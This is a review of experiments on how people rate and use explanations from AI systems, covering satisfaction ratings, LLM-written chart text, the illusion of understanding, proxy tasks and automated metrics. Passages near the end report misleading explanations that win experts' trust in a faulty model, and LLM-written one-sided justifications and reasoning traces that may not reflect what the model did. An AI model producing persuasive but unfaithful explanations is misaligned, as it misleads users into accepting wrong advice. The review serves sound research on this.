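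Only one of the survey's three ratings supports the claim in Shymanski et al.'s abstract that users found placebic and actionable explanations "equally satisfying". Besides testing for statistically significant differences, Shymanski et al. tested whether the groups' averages were within half a point of each other, because a sample may be too small to detect a real difference.

| Rating | What the statements were about | Placebic compared with actionable |
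|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agent | Enjoying the agent and being satisfied with its explanations | Equivalent within half a point |
| Satisfaction with the practice | Whether the practice prepared people for the test | No significant difference, but equivalence not shown |
| Explanatory power | Whether the explanations helped and gave insight | No significant difference, but equivalence not shown |

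The last two ratings tended to be higher for the actionable explanations, and a larger experiment might have found a real preference. In this experiment, the test clearly distinguished useful from empty explanations, but none of the ratings did. The rating closest to ordinary explanation satisfaction was the least sensitive of the three.

People given placebic explanations were about as satisfied with the practice as people given none, though Shymanski et al. had also expected the explanations to raise satisfaction. Together with Eiband's result, this suggests that an empty explanation may raise trust in some settings but not satisfaction in others.

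People who were more satisfied with the practice tended to make smaller test errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did people who rated the explanations higher for explanatory power (−0.32). Satisfaction with the agent was not significantly related to errors (−0.07). Shymanski et al. conclude that people felt more satisfied when they did well, whichever explanation they had received. But participants had already seen their test errors and bonuses when they filled in the survey, so they could have based these ratings on their results. A loan officer who rates an explanation on the day of a decision has no such feedback, because she may not learn for years whether the borrower repays.

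This experiment tested understanding of Social Security rather than of an AI system. The researchers wrote the actionable explanations themselves to match the calculator, and few participants knew the subject well. The results are therefore most relevant to systems that teach, as Shymanski et al. say. In an earlier experiment they ran with chess puzzles, people also scored better on tests after actionable explanations than after placebic ones.

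### Text from a language model beside a chart

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested how people respond to fluent explanations written by language models when they accompany XAI charts. Many of these charts are hard for non-specialists to read. For example, one common type uses hundreds of coloured dots to show how strongly each factor raised or lowered a model's predictions.

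In August 2026 they recruited 128 people online and showed them seven charts from areas such as credit risk, heart attack risk and factory inspection. Each person saw every chart both with and without an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order. The explanations followed a fixed structure that covered what the AI does, how to read the chart, what the chart shows in this case and why it matters. After each chart, people rated two statements on a five-point scale, one about whether they understood how the predictive model works and one about whether they trusted its prediction.

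The text raised rated understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Rated understanding rose for all seven charts, and it rose most among people who seldom used XAI tools. Results were similar for the 75 of 128 participants who passed all the attention checks. The pattern also held in an earlier sample of 63 people, who read explanations by the older model GPT-4o.

Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test understanding. Participants did not have to answer a question about a chart, predict a model's output, spot an error or make a decision. The researchers offer two explanations for their results, both consistent with their data. The text may have helped people understand the charts, or its logical-sounding prose may have created an illusion of understanding.

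Their analysis attributes 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust to the rise in rated understanding. This result is also inconclusive, because both ratings are opinions that each person gave at the same moment, and a generally favourable impression could have raised them together.

Some details of the experiment make the second reading plausible. Truss and colleagues instructed the language model to mention accuracy improvements where a source study reported them, so the text for the circuit-board chart included the finding that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust the system but doesn't help anyone read the chart. People also spent only about 5% longer on the pages with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant, although those pages had several more paragraphs. They may have skimmed the text, or read it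 instead of studying the chart.

The experiment also compared a chart with text to a chart without text. Given Eiband's result, such an experiment needs a third version with equally long and fluent text that contains no information about the chart. If that version raised ratings as much, the gain would come from the mere presence of text.

If a bank adds language-model text to its credit charts, its officers will probably report that they understand the model better and trust it more. The experiment provides no evidence that they will read the charts correctly or notice a wrong prediction, and more trust would be harmful if they accepted more bad advice. Such text can help in some settings. Truss and colleagues cite radiology research in which it improved diagnostic accuracy, but that research tested this by scoring the diagnoses. For high-stakes uses, they recommend comprehension checks,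 error-detection tasks and measures of how people rely on the AI. To test the credit chart, a researcher could first ask officers which factor the model weighs most heavily, then show them a case in which the model is wrong.

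## Tests of understanding after AI explanations

In some XAI experiments, people rate an explanation and also take a test of whether they can predict the AI's output. Researchers can check whether people who rate an explanation highly, or who say they understand the system, do better on the test. The ratings have mostly been only weakly related to the scores, although some of the experiments are too small to rule out a modest relationship.

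### Predicting a model with and without explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early experiment of this kind with 32 undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of models that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and of models that used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made predictions, saw explanations, and predicted the same cases again. The models were wrong on half of the cases, so nobody could score well just by giving the true answer.

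Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME lists the words or facts that counted most for or against the output, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a rule under which the output will very probably stay the same.
- The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that would change the output.
- The prototype method shows the most similar example that the model has learned.
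- The composite combines the other four.

Students also rated, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". The table compares these ratings with the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Rating, income | Change, income | Rating, reviews | Change, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.3 | 4.78 | +1.0 |
| Composite | 5.10 | +0.3 | 4.47 | +3.8 |
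| Anchor | 4.99 | +5.0 | 3.86 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 4.61 | +5.3 | 3.85 | −1.9 |
| Prototype | 4.20 | +1.7 | 4.45 | +3.7 |

The composite had the second-highest rating for the income model and hardly improved predictions. LIME had the highest rating for both models but clearly helped only with the income model, where its 11-point gain is the only statistically significant change in the table.

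Hase and Bansal also checked whether individual ratings predicted correct answers when students saw an explanation of one case and then predicted the output for an altered version of it. They found no evidence of this. For the reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for the income model was almost the same. Both ranges include zero, but they also include a relationship strong enough to be useful. If the upper figure held across the whole scale, students who gave a 7 would be right about 30 percentage points more often than students who gave a 1. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not ruled out an association.

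One of their examples suggests why ratings and test results might diverge. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the output for a version with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and other words changed too. A rule about "bittersweet" can be a good reason for the original output, which the rating question was about, but it doesn't help predict the output for a sentence without that word.

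Language models' explanations of their own answers seem to raise users' confidence much more than users' accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, a volunteer might see GPT-4's answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer for a sports car. Volunteers made each prediction first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

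Hong and Roth describe this as a modest improvement. With 700 questions in each phase, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Part of the rise in confidence may also come from seeing the same question twice, since the study had no comparison group that repeated the questions without an explanation.

The volunteers' written reasons show how an explanation can help or mislead. Some people did better when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Others abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that did not affect GPT-4's answer. One volunteer reasoned that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

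Hong and Roth also gave the prediction task to language models, which some researchers use as a cheap substitute for human participants. Explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. On questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A developer who tested explanations only on language models would have greatly overestimated how much they help people.

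### A loan model explained with SHAP

In these experiments, people rated explanations or their confidence in single predictions, not how well they understood the whole model. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked participants to rate their understanding of the whole model repeatedly, using a procedure adapted from the original experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending website, where an AI predicted the risk that each applicant would miss a payment. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each applicant.

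SHAP, a widely used XAI method, takes the difference between the model's prediction for an applicant and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the facts about the applicant. Each fact's share is the average change in the prediction when that fact is added to every possible combination of the other facts. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%. Participants saw 16 applications in a table, with facts that raised the predicted risk shaded red and facts that lowered it shaded blue. They could also load other applications or invent one and see the prediction.

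Chromik and colleagues ran the experiment with 40 people whom a moderator supervised by video call, and with 107 people who took part online on their own. There were up to five stages:

1. Only the online group studied the predictions for five minutes without explanations.
2. Participants explored the SHAP explanations for up to ten minutes.
3. They wrote an account, 50 to 100 words long, of how the model makes its predictions.
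4. They answered eight test questions. Six were forward simulation questions, in which they chose one of five ranges for an applicant's predicted risk. In the other two, they picked the applicant with the highest or lowest predicted risk out of three.
5. They saw how many questions they had got right, along with the model's predictions and the SHAP explanations for those cases.

After each stage, participants rated their understanding on a seven-point scale. A 1 meant they could name what information the model uses, a 4 meant they understood the relative importance of each fact, and a 7 meant they also understood how particular values affect the prediction and each other.

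| Average rating after | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group's ratings rose significantly after the explanations, although participants had also spent more time with the model by then. On the test, the online group averaged 2.66 correct answers out of eight and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Someone who knew one answer and guessed the other seven would score about as well as the online group. Wrong answers were closer to the model's prediction than random guesses would have been, so participants had learned a little about the model.

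The experiment can't show whether the explanations improved tested understanding, because everyone who took the test had already seen them. Understanding may have improved by too little to justify the rise in ratings, or not at all. After seeing their results, the online group rated their understanding lower on average than they had before seeing any explanation.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments show where they went wrong. One soon concluded that an applicant's credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other facts, then found a case that contradicted this. Others remembered a striking combination, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, and missed that another fact, such as gender, had also contributed. In a random forest, the effect of one fact can depend on the others. SHAP reduces these interactions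 to a single number for each fact, so the explanation for one applicant can look simple even if the model is complex. A loan officer could understand each of twenty such explanations and still be unable to predict the next recommendation.

### Whether this is the illusion of explanatory depth

Chromik and colleagues conclude that their participants were subject to the illusion of explanatory depth. The evidence for this is fairly good in the supervised group but weak in the online group.

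The supervised group's ratings fell after participants wrote an explanation, before they received any new information. The average fell by 0.65, a little over half a standard deviation, which is about the same size as the drop in the original experiments. Of the 40 participants, 19 lowered their rating by at least a point. The online group's average fell by only 0.14, which was not statistically significant, and 27 of the 107 participants lowered their rating.

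The online group lowered their ratings by almost a full point at the end, after seeing their test results. People who learn that they got three questions out of eight right have a good reason to lower their rating. The fall suggests that they had expected to do better, so it is evidence of overconfidence. It doesn't show that they specifically overestimated how well they could explain a mechanism, because Chromik and colleagues tested only the loan model and didn't compare it with any other kind of knowledge.

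The researchers attribute the difference between the groups to effort. Supervised participants spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations and 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 3.8 and 6.7 minutes online. People who write a quick, vague account may never run into the limits of what they know. The online group was also more confident in its test answers despite getting fewer right. But the supervised participants came from a university mailing list and the online participants from a crowdsourcing website, which could also have contributed to the difference. People may also have rated themselves more modestly with a moderator present.

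Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, found the classic drop with a different AI system. After 80 students, none studying computer science, tried to explain step by step how ChatGPT produces its answers, their ratings of their own understanding fell significantly. Elsayed and Verheyen had excluded people who wrote nothing or gave empty answers such as "I know how it works", which fits the idea that writing lowers ratings only when people make a serious attempt. Even so, about 36% of the remaining explanations described what ChatGPT does or how to use it rather than how it works.

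Another 90 students read a university's warning against submitting text from ChatGPT. The warning did not explain how ChatGPT works, yet these students rated their understanding of ChatGPT higher after reading it. Elsayed and Verheyen suggest that students may have thought the researchers expected higher ratings, or may have taken "understanding" to mean knowing what ChatGPT is for.

Students' ratings fell after they tried to explain ChatGPT, but they were just as likely as before to say they would submit its text as their own work. The replications on political policies had a similar result. However, most students had said from the start that they were unlikely to submit such text, so there was little room for a decrease.

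### When the explanation itself is wrong

Chromik and colleagues gave everyone the same kind of explanation. In practice, an explanation may not reflect what the model did, and users usually can't check. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the correctness of explanations affects people's understanding and their ratings of it.

Baer and colleagues showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each graph contained one stretch that determined its class, a peak for class A or a valley for class B, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the graph that the AI had supposedly used. For one group, the highlighting covered exactly the right stretch. For the others, they moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right stretch. Because the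 graphs were artificial, people could not rely on prior knowledge to make up for a poor explanation.

Participants practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's classification after each prediction. They then predicted its classifications for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the explanations | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the right pattern |
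|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

People's accuracy was significantly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. With fully correct explanations, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the classifications, and many others did little better than chance. Knowing which parts of the input the AI used was not enough, because people still had to work out what it was detecting there.

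People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their accuracy. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. This fell to 40% when the explanations were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct, although nobody in those two groups predicted more than 75% of the classifications correctly. These people had just completed 20 rounds with feedback, in which their predictions were right about half the time. Some may have formed a coherent idea of the wrong pattern. For example, misplaced heatmaps often highlighted a trend in the graph, and several people named a trend as the AI's rule.

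Baer and colleagues adapted five rating statements from Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Across all the groups, ratings of these statements correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but at most weakly with accuracy (0.24 or less). Participants who found the explanation helpful also tended to say that it was complete and that they understood the AI, so the five statements may all have measured one general impression.

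When the explanations were fully correct, the correlation between ratings and accuracy was between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five statements, so ratings gave some indication of who had understood. In the other groups, the correlation was mostly near zero.

The near-zero correlations in the groups with 70% and 55% correct explanations are not very informative. If everyone guessed on 20 questions, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5, so there were hardly any real differences in understanding that the ratings could correlate with. The group with 85% correct explanations is more informative because its scores varied well beyond what luck would produce, and most of the ratings still did not correlate with them. But with about 50 people in a group, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true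 one of almost 0.3 in either direction. Baer and colleagues present this part of their analysis as exploratory, and a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

If the pattern holds, a bank could use its officers' ratings as a rough guide to their understanding only if it already knew the explanations were correct. It would learn little from high ratings about whether the explanations were any good.

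The two tests of understanding also gave different results for some people. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of classifications when given fully correct AI explanations, only 12 described the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one and two described none. These 11 may have learned to recognise a shape that they could not put into words. This makes it harder to diagnose an illusion of explanatory depth, because people who can't explain a system may still be able to predict it. Predicting an AI well also doesn't necessarily mean making better decisions with it.

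### Chatbot explanations of other topics

People also use chatbots to learn about subjects other than AI, such as how a zipper works. Elsayed and Verheyen tested how well students think they understand ChatGPT, but did not test whether its explanations make people overestimate their knowledge of a topic.

*Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, a conference poster by Aslanov and Felmer (2025), reports a test of understanding after AI explanations. They gave 102 university students four general-knowledge questions and prepared a detailed answer to each with ChatGPT. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned the prepared answers. Another group read the same answers on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a control group received no answers. Students rated how good an explanation they could give, wrote the explanation, and then rated what they had written.

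Ratings fell most in the group that had used the chatbot, by 0.54 points more on a seven-point scale than among students who read the same text directly (*p* = 0.030) and by 0.90 points more than in the control group (*p* < 0.001). *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the chatbot group also wrote less accurate explanations than the students who read the text.

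Because the text was the same, the difference must come from how students received it. Asking a chatbot may raise confidence the way searching the internet does. Students may also read less carefully when a chatbot gives them an answer. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, a news article about another experiment, reports that most participants copied questions into a chatbot and accepted its answers with little checking, and that their confidence was high whether they were right or wrong.

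The evidence that chatbots increase the illusion of understanding is still limited. Each of Aslanov and Felmer's groups had only about 34 students, and the p-value for the comparison between using the chatbot and reading was not far below the usual threshold for statistical significance. A larger drop in self-rated understanding could also have two causes. Using a chatbot may have made students more confident at the start, or students may have judged their finished explanations more harshly, which would have been reasonable if those explanations were worse. Only the first would mean that the chatbot had inflated their sense of understanding.

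Other evidence suggests that AI tools can make people's judgements of their own understanding more accurate. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026), a master's thesis, reports that some AI-generated study tools helped students judge how well they had understood a text, compared with rereading it or reviewing a non-interactive ChatGPT study guide. The tools did not improve test scores over rereading.

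This suggests that the effect depends on what the tool makes people do. Aalto University's news article *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (2025) reports the researcher Fernandes's proposal that AI systems ask users to explain their reasoning further, so that they notice what they don't know. A similar writing task lowered ratings among Chromik and colleagues' supervised participants and Elsayed and Verheyen's students. The proposal would probably do less for people in a hurry, since the writing task barely changed the ratings of Chromik and colleagues' online participants until they saw their scores.

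## Proxy tasks compared with real decisions

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether the explanation design that does best when people predict an AI's output also does best when people make their own decisions, as researchers who use prediction tasks often assume. They ran both tasks with the same pictures and nearly the same explanations. People preferred one of the two designs when they predicted the AI's answers and the other when they gave their own.

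### Judging the fat content of meals

Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations came in two formats:

- Examples showed four other plates that the AI considered similar.
- Ingredient lists named the main ingredients that the AI had recognised on the plate.

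Either explanation format could expose a mistake by the AI. It once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could notice the error by comparing the plate with the examples. In another case, it listed avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

In the proxy experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's verdict. They could see the true fat content, so the task did not depend on what they knew about nutrition. In the decision experiment, 102 other people judged the plates themselves: 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw each format for half of the plates.

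| | Proxy task, examples | Proxy task, ingredient lists | Own decision, examples | Own decision, ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this format more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this format | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers, all plates | 64% | 64% | 74% | 73% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

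(The 74% and 73% are calculated from people's accuracy when the AI was right, 78% with examples and 81% with ingredient lists, and when it was wrong.)

The differences in trust and preference were statistically significant in both experiments, although the preference for ingredient lists was borderline (*p* = 0.05). The 15-point gap in catching the AI's errors was also significant (*p* = 0.01). There were only two possible answers, so people who missed an error had chosen the AI's wrong answer. Overreliance was therefore 37% with examples and 52% with ingredient lists, the format that people trusted more.

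The proxy task did not reveal this difference. When the AI was wrong, people predicted its verdict equally badly with both formats, and less accurately than chance. Many of them probably gave the true answer instead, which they could work out from the fat content on the screen.

Ingredient lists, the preferred format, reduced overall accuracy only slightly, because the AI was wrong on just a quarter of the plates and people did slightly better with the lists on the rest. A designer who chose the format by preference would have lost about 1.5 correct answers per 100.

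Buçinca and colleagues, usually cited for the reversal in preferences, also found that explanations improved accuracy. People got 46% of answers right without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with recommendations and explanations of either kind. Explanations also raised trust, perceived helpfulness and rated understanding compared with no explanation. Ratings and accuracy diverged only when people compared the two kinds of explanation.

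The gain from explanations is less certain than its *p*-value of 0.02 suggests. The test treated 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom had no explanations. The paper also doesn't report how often those 19 caught the AI's errors, so explanations may have helped people notice mistakes or may have persuaded them to follow a system that was more accurate than they were. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI would have alone.

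### Mental effort

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to people's tendency to avoid mental effort. People in the proxy task had to study the explanations to predict the AI's verdict, so they preferred the format that was easier to study. They rated ingredient lists as slightly more mentally demanding (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5), and 61% said the lists required more thinking.

People who make their own decisions can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that this happened with ingredient lists, because checking them took too much effort. They add that people may have considered the AI more competent because its explanations required more thought.

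This account is plausible but mostly untested. The paper reports mental demand only for the proxy task, so it doesn't show that people making their own decisions found the lists harder or read them less. The two groups also had different information, since only people in the proxy task knew the true fat content and could use it to judge the AI.

The researchers also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred examples, nine trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand, which resembled the opinions of people in the proxy task. The researchers suggest that speaking aloud made participants think about the explanations, much like cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept advice.

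The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If only 37% of people preferred examples, as in the online decision experiment, eight or more out of 11 would prefer them about 2% of the time. But the 11 were also a different kind of participant from the online workers, and no comparison group did the task silently in the same room.

Their decisions did not match the online results either. Many said that errors were easier to spot with examples, yet they agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with examples. Some did not notice that the plate differed from the four examples, or thought it was similar enough. Ingredient lists may work better once people read them properly, although a study of 11 people is only weak evidence for this. The study also shows that asking users to talk through a design can change the behaviour a researcher wants to observe.

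### Limits of the experiments

The researchers designed both the explanations and the AI's errors, and they tested two explanation formats in one domain. Only 65 people saw explanations while making decisions. If the errors were spread as in the proxy task, each person saw three errors with each format, so the 15-point gap represents about 29 of 195 answers. The researchers report that they repeated both experiments with almost identical set-ups and got the same main results. These repeats make a chance finding less likely but don't show that the pattern holds in other settings.

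Food is also unusually easy to check, because people can see the difference between churros and fries. A loan officer shown four supposedly similar borrowers would have to compare their incomes, debts and histories with the applicant's to find out whether they were similar. Examples might take her more effort than a list of reasons.

These experiments show that a proxy task can lead researchers to choose the wrong design, but finding out how often this happens would require making the same comparison across many domains and formats.

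### The case for proxy tasks

A decision score has its own weakness, which is that it mixes understanding of the AI with prior knowledge of the subject. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, analyse this by separating three things a person might understand: the true answer, the model's output, and whether the model is wrong. They argue as follows:

1. Most methods compute an explanation from the model alone, without using the true answer.
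2. If people can't see the model's output, the explanation gives them information about it, so they may predict the output better.
3. If people can see the output, they already have the model's best estimate of the true answer. An explanation computed from the same model adds no information about whether that estimate is right.
4. People can therefore use the explanation to catch errors only if they know something relevant about the task. Without such knowledge, they can do no better than follow the model.

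The paper illustrates this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of letters with the sports category, but still can't tell whether an article is about sport.

A loan officer who sees "two late payments" among a model's reasons can make a better decision if she knows that the bank recorded one of them by mistake. Another officer who understands the explanation equally well but doesn't know about the mistake would accept the wrong recommendation.

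The argument concerns the best that a rational person could do with one case, not what people learn over many cases or what they do in practice. An explanation could still raise accuracy by persuading people with little knowledge to follow a good model. In experiments, Chen and colleagues also found that people agreed with the AI more often when the researchers had removed the cues that let participants use their intuitions, and when the explanation matched those intuitions. They describe these results as supporting evidence, not as a direct test of the theorems.

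If a decision experiment fails, a proxy task can help show why. Officers who can't predict the model's output may need a clearer explanation. If they can predict it but still accept bad advice, they may lack the knowledge to challenge it, or may not be reading the explanations during real work.

Proxy tasks are less suitable for rejecting designs that haven't been tested on decisions. In the food experiments, people shown examples predicted only 40% of the AI's wrong verdicts, while people making their own decisions with examples rejected 63% of them. People can notice that an answer is wrong without being able to predict it.

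### Scores computed without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term "functionally-grounded evaluation" for scoring explanations by computation. These scores can replace tests on both proxy tasks and real decisions only if explanations with higher scores also help people more.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested scores for heatmaps that explain an image classifier's labels. They asked 320 lay people to judge whether the classifier had labelled images correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw either a heatmap or the three most similar training images.

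The scores measured how well each heatmap matched a box people had drawn around the object. For one heatmap method on images of everyday objects and animals, the scores correlated weakly with people's accuracy (0.15 to 0.22). In the other combinations of method and image set, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

This analysis covered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Accuracy here therefore meant how often people accepted correct advice, so the correlations don't show whether the scores predict how well people catch errors. As few as two people saw each pairing of image and heatmap, and such noisy data would push a real correlation towards zero. Baer and colleagues add that people could often recognise the object without using the heatmap.

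The accuracy figures fit the argument about prior knowledge. On the everyday images, people were right 76.1% of the time with similar images, 72.6% with Grad-CAM (a common type of heatmap), and 72.4% with the confidence score alone. A heatmap that highlighted the most prominent object without using the classifier gave 72.1%, about the same as Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, similar images reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. These averages come from sets with many misclassified and deliberately altered images, so they don't represent ordinary use.

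In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested a measure of how faithful heatmaps are to the model. They removed the pixels that a heatmap ranked as most important and recorded how far the model's score for its answer fell. A larger fall means a more faithful heatmap.

They recruited 1,150 people, who studied images with the classifier's outputs and one of six types of heatmap. People then predicted its outputs for new images without heatmaps, so they had to have learned something general about the classifier. The heatmaps' usefulness varied with the images:

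- In a set of huskies and wolves, the classifier relied on the background, such as snow. After three training sessions, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 84% of its outputs, compared with 63% for people who had seen none.
- For two families of leaves that are hard to tell apart by shape, three of the methods gave smaller but significant gains.
- For two species of fox, none of the methods helped.

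More faithful heatmaps were not more useful, and if anything were slightly less so. Heatmaps did worse when the highlighted regions looked alike in both categories. A heatmap may show that the classifier used a fox's ears but not which feature of the ears mattered. Many of Baer and colleagues' participants had the same difficulty.

Colin and colleagues compared only six methods in three settings, and the methods differed in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness. They also defined usefulness as success at predicting the classifier's output, which is a proxy task. Their results therefore show that one substitute for real decisions fails to predict another. According to Baer and colleagues, Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods using ratings, proxy tasks and computed scores, and found that the best method depended on the kind of evaluation.

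In the more recent *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied work closer to the loan officer's. They compared eight versions of the Shapley values that SHAP estimates. The versions differ in what they substitute for a missing fact, such as zero, the average or values from other cases. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from areas such as credit and fraud.

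No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate gains or losses. With three of the versions, the odds of a higher confidence rating were about 50% to 60% higher than without an explanation. Computed scores, including faithfulness, were not positively associated with how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt. The researchers report that explanations concentrated on fewer facts were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use.

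That analysis compared the scores with ratings, not with accuracy, so it doesn't directly show that the scores fail to predict good decisions. Five of the seven researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection vendor, but they have published the measurements for others to check. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations that describe what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Automated scores matched people's ratings only weakly, and combining several scores did not reliably improve the match.

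Some researchers simulate the users instead. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes training models as "proxy humans" on the information a person would see, paired with the correct answer. This can show whether an explanation contains the information a task requires, but not whether people will find and use it. Hong and Roth's experiment suggests that simulated and real users can differ greatly, since explanations helped language models far more than they helped people.

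## Decision experiments that record both ratings and accuracy

Researchers who collect ratings and score decisions from the same people can check whether the help people rate highest also leads to the most correct decisions. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments on meals, it did not, because people missed more of the AI's errors with the format they trusted more. Later experiments have made similar comparisons with exam problems, visual puzzles and job applications, often using explanations written by language models.

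Two earlier studies gave reasons to expect a gap between users' ratings and the accuracy of their decisions. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, found that people using an algorithm to help predict loan defaults or defendants' behaviour before trial could not effectively evaluate accuracy under any condition tested. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that misleading explanations could lead domain experts to trust a problematic model.

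### Explanations of answers to hard science problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how explanations affect people who can't check an AI's answer themselves. They showed high school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems each from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, had solved four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

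The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five versions:

- The answer only.
- The answer with R1's reasoning trace, which is the full text that R1 wrote before answering.
- The answer with a short summary of the trace, written by another model.
- The answer with a one-sided justification. The researchers told a different model, DeepSeek V3, to explain why the answer was correct.
- The answer with arguments on both sides, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

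After judging each answer, everyone except the answer-only group said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| What people saw | Rated helpful | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | not asked | 53.8% |
| One-sided justification | 83.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments on both sides | 72.4% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 60.4% |

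People rated the one-sided justification the most helpful and the trace the least, yet people who saw the trace judged slightly more answers correctly. The ratings are also odd because the question was about how the model reached its answer, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided justification for an answer it had not produced. R1 did generate the trace on its way to the answer, although Palod and colleagues cite research showing that traces do not always reflect what a model did.

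Ratings were closely related to whether people accepted the answer. People accepted it 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful. However, their judgements were less accurate when they found the trace helpful (55.8% correct) than when they found it unhelpful (66.7%). With arguments on both sides, judgements were more accurate when people found the arguments helpful (64.0% correct) than when they did not (50.9%). A high rating was therefore not a reliable sign of good judgement across the two formats. People rated each explanation just after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

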